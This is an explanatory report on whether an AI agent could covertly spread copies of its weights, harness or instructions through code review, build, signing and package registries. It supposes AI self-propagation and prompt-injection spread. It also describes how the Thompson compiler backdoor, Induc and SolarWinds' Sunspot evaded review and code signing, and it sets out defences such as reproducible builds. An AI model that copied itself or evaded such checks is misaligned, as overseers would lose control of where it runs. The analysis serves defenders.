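# Could an AI agent covertly spread itself through software build and deployment pipelines?

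## How software reaches users, and what it would mean for an agent to spread that way

A software supply chain is the series of steps that turns source code, the text programmers write, into a program running on somebody's machine. People or programs write the code, reviewers read it, automated systems build and test it, and other systems publish and install the result. Most programs also contain code from other projects, each with its own supply chain, so a change to one small library can end up in products whose owners have never heard of it.

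AI agents now work inside this chain. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without human intervention. A coding agent can edit files, run tests and propose changes to a project, and some agents have broader permissions. Before weighing evidence on whether such an agent could use the chain to place copies of itself on other machines without anyone noticing, we need to be clear about how the chain works and what "copy" and "noticing" mean here.

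### One change, from repository to running program

Suppose a volunteer fixes one faulty line in a small library that reads dates. The library's code is kept in a repository, the shared store of a project's source code and its history. Version-control software saves the fix as a new revision with an author, a time and an identifier. In Git, the most common version-control software, the identifier is a cryptographic digest of the content, so altering the revision later would change its identifier.

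The volunteer then opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone else is supposed to review before it is accepted. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes and release new versions, compares the old line with the new one and merges the fix. At this step, users trust the maintainer's judgement and rely on the hosting service to enforce any rules the project has set. The step leaves a record of the revision, the discussion, the approval and the name of the account that merged the fix.

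The value of that record depends on the rules behind it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard that grades those rules. At its strictest grade for source code, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted persons, defined as humans, to agree to every change on a protected branch, such as the line of development from which releases come. They must agree to the final version, so an edit made during review needs review too. However, an organisation may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, if no person acting alone can influence its identity or code. A language-model agent fits that condition poorly because, even if its code is fixed, its behaviour depends on the text it reads, and outsiders can write some of that text.

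SLSA illustrates the weak point at this step with SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project. A contractor with repository access pushed a change that redirected funds to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught the change.

Merging the date fix starts the pipeline, the automated steps that test, build, publish and deploy software after a change to its code. A build platform fetches the source and the other packages it depends on, sets up a fresh environment, runs the project's build steps, and produces an artifact, the finished file. SLSA's *Terminology* treats the user who orders a build as untrusted and the platform's control plane as trusted. The control plane runs each build, and the project's own steps should not be able to influence it. At the middle build grade and above, it also issues provenance, a signed record of which source, builder and steps produced the artifact. Without provenance,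 a project has only the platform's logs as a record of how the artifact was built.

The next step is code signing, in which the project or its pipeline attaches a cryptographic signature showing who released the artifact and that it has not changed since. Anyone can check the signature, but it doesn't show whether the contents were sound when they were signed. Users therefore have to trust whoever controls the key. According to SLSA, where users accept only packages signed with one particular key, access to that key amounts to control over what those users install.

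The signed library then goes to a package registry, a public service such as npm or PyPI from which developers install other people's code. Publishing a new version makes the registry point the library's name at a new artifact. Anyone who holds a publishing credential, which is a secret or short-lived token, can do this. With trusted publishing, which many projects now use instead of stored passwords, the registry accepts releases from a named pipeline that proves its identity with short-lived tokens. Each release leaves a record of the version number, the time, the identity that published it and, if the project supplies it, the provenance. In the Codecov attack, an intruder used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file directly to the storage from which customers downloaded. According to SLSA, provenance would have shown that the file had not come from the expected build.

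Deployment happens in other people's pipelines. A company's build downloads the date library from the registry, packs it into a product and installs the product on the company's servers. Probably nobody there reads the changed line. Some operators check provenance automatically. SLSA gives the example of a small team whose servers check a database of expected sources and builders before running anything. Elsewhere, the only trace may be a version number in an installation log. SLSA grades each artifact separately, so a high grade for the product does not extend to the libraries inside it.

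Security therefore depends heavily on one human judgement, the maintainer's decision to merge a change. Later checks can establish that the running program matches the source the maintainer approved, but not that the maintainer was right to approve it. SLSA explicitly excludes code quality and malicious producers from its scope.

### What a coding agent may do

Developers give coding agents some combination of five rights. An agent that can read a repository can study the code and its history, and see any passwords left there. An agent that can propose changes can't alter the product until somebody accepts them. An agent that can merge changes can decide what goes into the next build. An agent that can trigger builds can run code on the pipeline's machines, which may hold secrets. An agent that can publish releases can change what people outside the project install.

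In practice, having one of these rights can give an agent another. An agent that can merge changes can in effect publish them if the project's pipeline releases every merged change automatically. Even an agent that can only propose changes can cause code to run if the pipeline tests every proposal as soon as it arrives.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is an example of a tightly restricted agent. It can reach only the repository where it is working, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, and it does not merge its own work. It can push only to branches set aside for it, and the person who asked for a pull request cannot approve it, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. By default, GitHub also treats the agent like an outside contributor, so a person must press a button before its changes trigger any automated workflow,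 because workflows may have access to tokens and secrets. GitHub advises that person to be especially alert to changes in workflow files.

Administrators can loosen much of this. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting, introduced in March, that lets these workflows run without approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a September change that lets administrators count Copilot's review towards a repository's required approvals. This option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen files. A project that turns it on could satisfy its own approval rule with one human and one model, but that would not satisfy SLSA's two-party rule, which counts only humans.

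Other agents run on a developer's computer under the developer's identity. Unless the developer restricts such an agent, it can do whatever the developer's stored credentials allow, which for the maintainer of a popular package can include merging code and publishing releases. "Repository access" can therefore mean anything from writing to a single isolated branch to publishing a release, so an incident report is hard to interpret unless it includes the agent's specific permissions.

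### How much code agents write, and who reads it

At the large AI companies, models already write most new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to its engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

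For public projects, researchers have to count the marks that agents leave, such as a signature on a commit or a recognisable bot account, so their totals are minimums. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests on GitHub, the latest from late November, and found an agent's mark on 17.8%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests merged in open-source AI projects by the middle of the year.

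It is less clear how many of these changes a person reads before they are merged. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared AI-written and human-written pull requests within the same repositories. Most of the AI-written ones got no review, and other AI agents wrote most of the reviews that did occur. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites their figure of 61.4% for pull requests with no human review. The data come from 2025, though, and practice has changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent pull requests without review fell steadily over its observation period. It also found that projects chose which changes to leave unreviewed. Among projects that merged any unreviewed work, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

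The measured rate of human review depends on the choice of projects as much as on the date. Amplifying left out small personal repositories and looked at 268 agent pull requests merged in July and August 2026; 44% had a human reviewer other than the author. Bodkin and colleagues found much higher rates at prominent AI developers and larger organisations with notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without detected AI use had a human review. The rate for those with AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor. By June 2026, however, human comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of their early 2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on other changes. The human review rate was below 30% for accounts that merged hundreds of pull requests a quarter, whether or not they used AI.

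It seems most likely that a person still usually approves an agent's change in well-run projects, though after less discussion than a few years ago, and that often nobody does in the many smaller projects. Sometimes a second model reviews the change. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) call this "closed-loop AI review" in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, but caution that a human may also have looked at the change without appearing in their data.

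### Weights, harness and instructions

An agent has several parts, which spread in different ways. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and the term also covers the files that store them. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Self-exfiltration happens when a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control without permission. Self-propagation is broader and includes any case where an agent causes more copies of itself to run, whether it copies the weights, the harness or the instructions. A worm, the older counterpart in computer security, is a program that spreads copies of itself without a person directing each step.

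| What spreads | What the copy needs in order to run | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hardware able to hold and run a model that may be very large, and software to serve it | Whoever controls the hardware or the account that pays for it |
| Harness | An ordinary computer, a network connection and working access to a model hosted elsewhere | The model's host, by cutting off access; the computer's owner |
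| Instructions | Another agent that reads the text and follows it | That agent's operator; anyone able to remove the text |

If a model's weights are private, a copy of the agent would need stolen weights to escape the control of the company that trained the model. Weights are also the hardest part to send through a pipeline built for small packages. A harness is small enough to spread this way, but it must call the model's host at every step, and the host can log and refuse those calls. That safeguard is weaker if the harness calls an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because any server could then be the host and the model's developer could not cut off access.

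Instructions are the smallest thing an agent would need to send. They spread by prompt injection, which means placing text where another AI agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The receiving agent supplies the model, computer and permissions. The definition above includes this case because the practical result is another agent pursuing the same end, and a defender who watched only for weights or software would miss it. One can fairly object that the second agent is hardly a copy, since it may run on a different company's model and share only a task with the first.

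The distinction also matters for policy. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, which holds that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The sentence they quote does not define a copy. A laboratory could keep its weights fully secure and still fail to meet this standard if its agents were free to install their harness elsewhere.

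In all three cases, a stored copy does nothing until it runs. A harness inside a published package, for example, is inactive until someone installs the package and the program starts, so evidence that an agent published something does not prove that the agent propagated.

### What "covert" can mean

A change is hidden when the people responsible for the code cannot see what it does. The harmful part may look harmless in review or be missing from the source altogether. In the attack on event-stream, a JavaScript package, the attacker published a malicious version without a matching update to the source code, so a reader of the repository would have found nothing wrong. Provenance can expose such a mismatch, and so can a reproducible build, which gives bit-for-bit the same artifact whenever anyone builds the same source in the same way. Neither helps when a reviewer misunderstands a malicious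 line that is in the source.

An agent's authorship can be hidden even when everyone can see the change. This is common and mostly innocent. Copilot's cloud agent lists the developer who assigned the task as co-author, so both are on record. But according to Amplifying, work done inside a code editor often appears under the developer's name alone, and some ways of merging remove an agent's marks. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that an agent was concealing anything, though it makes an investigation harder because the logs will name a person who may never have seen the change.

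A running copy is hidden when its process runs on a machine without the owner's knowledge. Reviewing source code is little help in finding one. Records of the running system are more useful, such as process lists, network traffic, and bills for computing or model calls.

One of these forms of concealment can occur without the others. For example, an agent could openly publish a package under its own label, and the package could still start a process on a stranger's server that the stranger never discovers. A pull request merged without review is less well hidden than a backdoor that survives inspection, because an investigator could still find the change by reading the project's history.

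The cases that follow include attacks by people, incidents with AI agents and laboratory experiments. Three questions apply to each: what access the act needed, whether public evidence shows an AI agent doing the same, and what stopped it or would have. The SushiSwap attack needed write access to the repository, and a second reviewer would have stopped it. Many agents now have the access that the contractor had, but that alone is not evidence that an agent has used it in that way or would get away with it.

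## Ken Thompson's compiler: a hidden change that copies itself through builds

A compiler is a program that translates source code into an executable, a file of instructions that a computer can run. It runs during the build step, after a maintainer has approved the source and before anyone signs the result. Reviewers of the source therefore rely on the compiler to translate it faithfully.

A compiler is itself compiled from source code, usually by an older copy of the same compiler. *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS* (Jansen, 2025) gives widely used compilers for C, Rust and Go as examples. Each new version descends from a long line of earlier executables, very few of which anyone has read. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a hidden change could pass down that line in his lecture accepting the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. He gave the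 lecture in October 1983 and it was published in 1984.

### Thompson's argument

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with an old student exercise in which the student writes a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can include any amount of extra material, which it also copies.

Thompson then shows that a compiler's executable can contain information that its source lacks. Suppose the maintainers of a C compiler want it to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, a control character whose code number is 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognize the symbol, so they first write the number 11 in the new compiler's source, then build and install it. They can then replace the number with the symbol, because the installed compiler can translate it. The source no longer contains the number, but each new compiler still gets it from the compiler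 that built it.

The same trick can hide harmful code. Thompson altered the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted code that accepted either the user's password or one Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have found this quickly, so Thompson added a second alteration that inserted both alterations into the new executable whenever the compiler compiled itself. After building and installing this compiler once, Thompson could restore the original source. The executables of the compiler and the login program would still contain the hidden code however often anyone rebuilt them from the clean source.

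Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could not trace. According to David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), Paul Karger and Roger Schell were the first to describe the idea publicly, in a 1974 study of Multics, an early operating system.

For *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) obtained the original code from Thompson, 99 lines and a 20-line script, dated it to June 1975 at the latest and ran it on a simulated Unix machine. Thompson also tried the altered compiler on colleagues at Bell Labs. Another group there installed it, and the group's login program eventually acquired the hidden password. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected the attack. According to Cox, a bug made the compiler grow slightly when it compiled itself, and the group noticed the growth and eventually got back to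 a clean version. Thompson said in 2023 that the group broke the hidden change without finding out what it was. These accounts are compatible if the group noticed the growth but never learned its cause.

The argument proves that reading source code, however carefully, cannot establish what an executable does if the compiler is untrustworthy. Rebuilding from clean source with the same compiler doesn't solve the problem. Thompson drew a broader conclusion: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." That doesn't follow, because other kinds of checks might work where reading the source fails.

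The attack also requires somebody to install an altered executable in the first place, so the attacker needs access closer to the right to publish releases, or to control of a build machine, than to the right to merge changes. An attacker could instead get the alteration merged into the source for one release and delete it later, but the repository's history would normally preserve it. Every later compiler must be built with the altered one or one of its descendants. The hidden code must also keep recognising its targets as their source changes, and if it fails to recognise the compiler even once, the next version won't contain it. Wheeler calls this weakness fragility, but warns that it helps defenders less than one might expect.

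### The Induc virus

A virus discovered in August 2009 had been spreading in a similar way among users of Delphi, a programming tool. *A short history of Induc*, published on the antivirus company Kaspersky's Securelist site, explains that an infected program checked whether the computer had one of four older versions of Delphi. If so, the program added the virus's code to a library file that Delphi built into other programs. Programs compiled on that computer then carried the virus to other developers, whose source code showed nothing wrong.

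Schouwenberg (2009) points out in *How clean is clean?* that Induc was simpler than Thompson's attack. It altered a library supplied with the Delphi compiler, and it didn't have to survive a rebuild of the compiler because Delphi's users received the compiler already built. Its author also didn't need any rights over the victims' repositories or releases, because a developer only had to run an infected program.

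The virus spread widely. Securelist reports infected versions of the AIMP media player and the QIP messaging program, and infected software on CDs given away with magazines. It guessed that there might be millions of copies. The security company Sophos received more than 3,000 different infected programs, according to eWeek's *Security Researchers Find Virus Targeting Delphi Programs*. Some of the infected programs were themselves malware for stealing bank details, which several criminal groups had compiled on infected computers, evidently without knowing about the infection.

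The virus seems to have gone unnoticed for about a year before Aleksandr Alekseev, a Russian programmer, identified it on 12 August 2009. The earliest infected files that Securelist describes date from November or December 2008, which would mean about nine months, but this is uncertain because Delphi did not record when it built a file. Schouwenberg mentions confirmed cases almost 12 months old and thinks the virus went unnoticed for over a year.

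Schouwenberg says that the virus's code was easy to see in an infected file unless someone had disguised the file after compiling it. The virus went unnoticed because it did nothing except copy itself, and because automated analysis revealed little on computers without Delphi. EurekaLog (2009), a blog for Delphi developers, reported that the antivirus company Symantec first said a sample contained no malicious code. Antivirus companies had also put infected programs on their lists of files known to be safe.

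Some integrity checks even interfered with removing the virus. QIP compared itself with a stored checksum each time it started, but its developers had computed that checksum after the infection, so QIP stopped working properly once an antivirus program removed the virus. A code signature made after an infection would likewise match only the infected version.

Schouwenberg also mentions a virus from 1997 that targeted the libraries of Turbo Pascal, another compiler, but does not say whether it spread widely.

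### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Thompson's attack works because every later compiler descends from a corrupted one. Wheeler's defense, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler that does not descend from it. Henry Spencer sketched the idea in a short 1998 posting, and Wheeler later worked out its assumptions, gave a formal proof and tested it.

Here, A is the suspect compiler, S is its published source, and T is an unrelated compiler. The procedure below is for the simplest case, in which A's makers say they built A from S using a compiler that was also built from S.

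1. Compile S with T. The result, B, should do everything that A is supposed to do, but its bytes will differ from A's because T translates source code differently.
2. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

In Wheeler's notation, C = compile(S, compile(S, T)). If A is honest, C and A should be identical, even though A and T may have nothing in common. Wheeler explains why with a program that adds two and two. Two compilers will turn it into different machine instructions, but both versions must print 4. Likewise, A and B are different translations of the same source, so they should produce the same compiler when given S as input. If A contains a hidden change that S lacks, B will not inherit it, because T produced B, so C will be clean and will not match A.

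If A's makers used a compiler built from some other source, such as an earlier version of S, the first step has to use that source instead. Wheeler also recommends repeating the makers' own build beforehand to check that it produces A again. It often doesn't, because many organisations don't record everything that went into a build.

The method assumes that S does not rely on chance or on uncontrolled details such as the time of day, so that the same input always gives the same output, as a reproducible build requires. T must handle the programming language in the way S requires. The tester must also have good reason to believe that T, the computer and the comparison program contain nothing that would corrupt this test. T may be slow or otherwise unsuitable for daily use, and may even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect the result.

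One objection is that separately written programs may not be fully independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in the 1980s that programs written separately to the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that this concerns accidental errors, and that two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying attack by accident. It is harder to rule out that somebody deliberately altered both. If the same AI agent had contributed to A and T, a tester would need to examine that connection before calling them independent.

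A match shows that A corresponds to S, but S itself could still be harmful. Someone still has to read the source, which is far easier than reading an executable. A mismatch is weaker evidence, since an ordinary bug or an unrecorded build setting can also cause one. When Wheeler tried the method on GCC, a large, widely used C compiler, many early attempts failed for such reasons before one succeeded. The method also detected a deliberate attack in a small compiler.

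### Starting from a program small enough to read

Diverse double-compiling still requires a trusted second compiler. Bootstrappable builds reduce what people must take on trust to a very small program, called a seed, from which they build everything else in stages.

The best-known chain comes from Guix, a Linux distribution (a complete operating system with its collection of software). Its seed turns a text file of byte values into an executable. The seed's own source is such a file, with comments, so a reader can check every byte of the program against the text. Guix uses the seed to build a slightly more capable tool, uses that tool to build another, and eventually reaches a compiler for a simple form of C. The chain then continues through Mes, which includes a fuller C compiler, and an old version of GCC to modern software.

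LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023) reported that Guix had traced more than 22,000 packages back to a seed of 357 bytes. By October 2025 the seed for x86, the usual processor family in PCs, was down to 181 bytes, according to Janneke Nieuwenhuizen's *GNU Mes' Full Source Bootstrap fixes "Trusting Trust"* (2025). It also said that Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, had used the project's solution for over five years. Nieuwenhuizen, who wrote Mes, did not claim that it had fully solved Thompson's problem.

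Jansen built a complete installation of NixOS, another Linux distribution, from a seed that a person could check by hand. The build took a little over 17 hours on a virtual machine and still used a ready-made Rust compiler. In January 2026 NixOS merged a separate project of the same kind into its main package collection, according to a contributor's post on NixOS Discourse, *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*.

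These chains still depend on more than the seed. A developer in NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026) said that NixOS also needed ready-made hardware with its built-in software, a running Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and a program to carry out the builds. Other projects use much smaller kernels for the early stages, but a participant in GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) said in June that starting without Linux worked only on 32-bit x86 machines. Most NixOS users also download packages that somebody else has built, so they benefit from the chain only if they, or someone they trust, rebuild those packages and compare the results. A bootstrapped system will also compile a malicious line that a maintainer has accepted into the source.

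### What an AI agent would have to carry

There seems to be no public case of an AI agent planting a self-copying change in a compiler. An agent that tried to spread its weights this way would have to add vastly more data than Thompson did, and a large model needs special hardware that an ordinary build machine lacks. In Cox's reconstruction, the hidden change added 2,194 bytes to a compiler of 10,724 bytes, and it ran on any machine that could run the compiler. The Bell Labs group became suspicious of a compiler that was growing by only about one byte per build.

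Size would be much less of an obstacle for a harness or a set of instructions, but a harness would have to keep contacting its model over the network. Induc made no network connections, and according to Securelist, antivirus companies would have found it much sooner if it had done anything beyond copying itself. A working agent would be more noticeable than Induc, although its calls to a model would attract less attention on a machine where developers already use coding agents.

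## SolarWinds, 2020: code altered during the build and signed by its maker

Unlike Ken Thompson, who hid his change in a compiler, the intruders who attacked SolarWinds, an American software company, swapped the source code just before the compiler read it. They targeted Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote in its alert *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* that Orion was valuable to attackers because administrators commonly give it extensive privileges.

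### How the malicious code got into Orion

SolarWinds never established how the intruders first got in, but its report *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* lists three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee. Investigators found that the intruders had compromised credentials and had been inside the development environment and internal systems, including email, for at least nine months before October 2019. The company's earlier *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the first suspicious activity to September 2019.

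The intruders altered the October 2019 release of Orion, apparently only to test whether they could insert code, and SolarWinds sent that release to customers, according to Krebs on Security (2021). On 20 February 2020 the intruders began inserting a backdoor, now known as Sunburst.

They did this with a second program, Sunspot, which ran on the build server. CrowdStrike, one of the security companies that investigated the attack, explains in its analysis *SUNSPOT* that the program checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion and, if so, replaced a source file before the compiler read it. Schneier on Security's *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion* (2021) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that Sunspot also had safeguards to stop the altered builds from failing, since a failed build might have alerted the developers.

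SolarWinds said in a regulatory filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), that the backdoor was never in Orion's source code repository. Someone who read all of the source code and its history would therefore not have found it.

SolarWinds signed the altered builds and released them as ordinary updates between March and June 2020. In June the intruders, still undetected, removed their code from the build environment.

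### Who received it, and how it came to light

Orion had about 33,000 customers, and SolarWinds first estimated that fewer than 18,000 had the affected versions, according to Krebs on Security (2020). That figure was based on download records, but some news reports mistakenly gave 18,000 as the number of customers hacked. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through Sunburst. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact the attackers. Network records suggested that only a very small proportion of the rest had any contact with the attackers' control server.

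FireEye, a security company, discovered the corrupted updates in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own systems, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*. SolarWinds says it learned of the attack on 12 December. By then the intruders had had access for nearly two years, and the first malicious updates were about nine months old. SolarWinds identified two earlier customer support cases that, in hindsight, it thought might be related to the attack. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies without finding the cause.

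The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. CISA found evidence that the attackers had entered some networks by means other than Orion's updates.

### What the signature proved

To sign a file, a vendor's system computes the file's hash, a short string that in practice changes if even one bit of the file changes. The system then uses a private key, which the vendor keeps secret, to produce a signature from the hash. The customer's computer computes the hash again from the file it received and uses the vendor's public key to check that the signature matches. An organisation that the operating system trusts confirms, in a certificate, that the public key belongs to the vendor.

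If the check succeeds and the cryptography is sound, the customer knows that someone or something able to use the private key signed the file, and that the file hasn't changed since. The check doesn't show what happened to the file before it was signed, including whether it came from the source code in the repository or whether anyone looked at it.

The signature on the altered Orion software was genuine. Sunspot swapped the source code before it was compiled, and SolarWinds' release process then signed the resulting program, so the attackers didn't need to steal the signing key. Customers' computers checked the file and correctly found that it came from SolarWinds and hadn't been altered since it was signed. Code signing would have exposed a change made after signing, for example on a download server.

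Provenance might not have helped either. A provenance record can correctly name the repository and the build platform even when hostile code ran inside the build, as SLSA points out about the TanStack compromise of May 2026.

### Building the same source twice

Orion's customers had no way to compare the signed program with its source. Reproducible builds allow this comparison. A build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate all the specified artifacts bit for bit (Levsen 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). The developers or distributors specify which details of the environment matter, such as the compiler version.

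Most builds don't meet this definition unless somebody has worked on them. According to Levsen, who has worked on reproducible builds since 2014, the most common cause of differences is timestamps, because many tools write the build time into the artifact. The second is the path of the build directory, he says. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) also mentions the order in which a computer lists files, the versions of compilers and other build tools, and settings on the build machine. Developers can remove many of these differences, for example by making the tools use a fixed date from the source history instead of the current time.

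An independent rebuilder finds the exact version of the source that a published artifact is supposed to have come from, recreates the build environment on a separate machine, and runs the build. It then compares the hashes of the two artifacts. If the published artifact contains the maker's signature, the rebuilder has to leave the signature out of the comparison, because only the maker can produce it.

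Suppose the maker of the date library from the earlier example publishes a new version and an unrelated group rebuilds it. The table shows four possible outcomes, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| What happened | Hash of the maker's artifact | Hash of the rebuilt artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Both built clean source, using a fixed date | 71c4 | 71c4 |
| Both built clean source, but each build recorded the current time | 5e0a | d9b3 |
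| An intruder swapped the source on the maker's build machine | 3d58 | 71c4 |
| A maintainer had merged a malicious line into the source | b6f2 | b6f2 |

The intruder's swap and a harmless difference in timestamps both change the hash, so someone has to inspect the artifacts to find out which caused a mismatch. Diffoscope, a tool from the Reproducible Builds project, unpacks both artifacts and lists their differences, which makes it easy to tell a changed date from an added function.

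### What rebuilding would have caught

Rebuilding Orion on a machine without Sunspot and comparing the two builds would have exposed the backdoor. A second build on the same server could have contained the same backdoor and matched the first. Only SolarWinds could have done the rebuild, because Orion's source code wasn't public. SolarWinds says it now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate user credentials, and compares the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection. Customers still have to trust the company's comparison, whereas anyone can repeat it for open-source software.

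The two builders also must not share a component that could be compromised. If both use the same corrupted compiler, Thompson's attack makes them produce matching artifacts, and diverse double-compiling is the better test.

Rebuilding also can't detect malicious code that is already in the source, as the last row of the table shows. If Sunburst had been in Orion's repository, every rebuild on an uncompromised machine would have reproduced it. The attackers would then have had to get it past anyone reading the source, a risk they avoided by inserting it on the build server.

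Rebuilders can also start from the wrong source. Some projects publish release archives that differ from their repositories, as happened with the XZ Utils backdoor, so a rebuild from the archive does not check the release against the repository. Release labels in a repository can move to a different revision after publication. Even a provenance record can name the wrong revision. For one release of the Python package freezegun, Dietrich and White found that the record pointed to the revision that had started the release process, before the process updated the version number, so the rebuild produced the previous version.

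### How much software independent rebuilders can check

Coverage is best where one organisation builds everything. Debian, a large Linux distribution, builds packages on its own machines and records the environment of each build in a file. An independent service, reproduce.debian.net, uses these records to repeat the builds and compares the results with the packages that Debian distributes. Levsen reports that in May 2026, 97.2% of packages for ordinary PCs (the amd64 architecture) matched in forky, the next Debian release, and 95.6% in trixie, the current one. The figure for trixie's security updates was only 82.7%, though 15 source packages accounted for the mismatches. Reproducible Builds gives a figure of 95.4% for forky in a separate test that varies the build conditions to find weaknesses.

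Debian has also started to enforce reproducibility. Since May, its release system has blocked new packages that don't build reproducibly from entering forky, as well as packages that used to build reproducibly but no longer do. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, which Debian (2026) expects to become fewer. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

Levsen counted five or six installations of the rebuilding software for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He asked for more so that users wouldn't have to rely on his own. Systems for publicly comparing the installations' results were still future work. In April, Reproducible Builds (2026) reported that openSUSE's build service had added reproducibility checks. In July, Reproducible Builds (2026) announced a page of rebuilds for OpenWrt, an operating system for routers.

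A package that is reproducible when it is released may not remain so. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions that the app distributor F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible. According to the July report's summary, 83% could still be rebuilt and 94% of those were identical to the originals, so about 78% of the total were still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. It is therefore better to rebuild a package soon after release than to wait until someone becomes suspicious.

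Coverage is much lower on npm and PyPI, where maintainers build packages themselves, on their own computers or on hosted services, and upload the result. Neither registry has a complete record of these builds. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the latest versions of 34,005 packages from four registries, using only information available to outsiders. They counted a rebuild as a match if it was identical to the published package or differed only in details such as timestamps, documentation and certain metadata. The table gives their results for packages without provenance, the great majority. The last column is the product of the other two.

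| Registry | Rebuild completed | Match, among completed rebuilds | Match, among all packages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | about 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | about 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | about 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | about 27% |

These figures leave out packages with no link to a public repository, which make up 15% to 42% of packages depending on the registry, so coverage of whole registries is probably lower. But a better tool might rebuild some packages that this one couldn't.

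Packages with provenance did better. On npm, 72.4% of their rebuilds were completed, and 73.2% of those matched. Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the provenance record, and found that using it raised the share of matches by at most 3.6 percentage points. Most of the advantage came from the way these projects build and release their software, which suggests that requiring provenance would not solve the problem by itself. The researchers traced 61% of mismatches to different versions of build tools or dependencies, files that the project's pipeline had generated, or changes that the pipeline had made to the source.

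Google's OSS Rebuild is the best-known attempt to do this work for the registries. It infers likely build instructions for a package, rebuilds it, and removes unimportant differences, such as compression, before comparing the result with the published version (Suozzo, 2025, *Introducing OSS Rebuild*). If the two match, Google publishes signed provenance for the package. By July 2025 it had done this for thousands of packages on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, but the project covers only the most popular packages in each registry, according to Google's *OSS Rebuild*.

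Solarin and colleagues compared OSS Rebuild with their own tool on 600 popular packages. OSS Rebuild verified 158 (26%), and their tool verified 331. Half of the packages were ones OSS Rebuild did not yet support. Among those it did support, it verified 46% on npm, 27% on Crates.io and 26% on PyPI.

Dietrich and White ran OSS Rebuild on 10,449 releases of popular PyPI packages written only in Python, which are easier to rebuild. It produced a package for 56.5% of the releases, and 19.1% of those packages, or about 11% of all the releases, were bit-for-bit identical to the published version. Most of the differences were in metadata, such as the name and version of the tool that built the package. When they ignored such differences, they could establish equivalence for 78.9% of the rebuilds whose source code they had matched to the published package.

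Ignoring differences makes the method more useful, but it requires deciding in advance which differences cannot matter. Solarin and colleagues caution that their looser matches are evidence that a package corresponds to its source, but don't prove that every ignored difference is harmless.

The low rate of exact matches also makes a mismatch less informative. Suppose that tampering always changes the hash and that nearly all packages in these studies are untampered. About 2.8% of Debian forky's packages for ordinary PCs fail to match, so a tampered package is roughly 36 times as likely to mismatch as an untampered one (1 ÷ 0.028). In Dietrich and White's OSS Rebuild results, 80.9% fail to match exactly, so the ratio is only about 1.2. A mismatch in Debian is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a mismatch on PyPI is almost no evidence of tampering until someone has ruled out the harmless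 causes.

### Whether a coding agent would have the same access

The attack on Orion required a program running on the build server during the build, with permission to see what else was running and to overwrite source files. The intruders also had many months to study the company's systems. An agent that can only write to a repository has none of this. Its changes to the source go into the project's history, where other people can find them. There seems to be no public case of an AI agent secretly swapping source code during a build so that the vendor signed the result.

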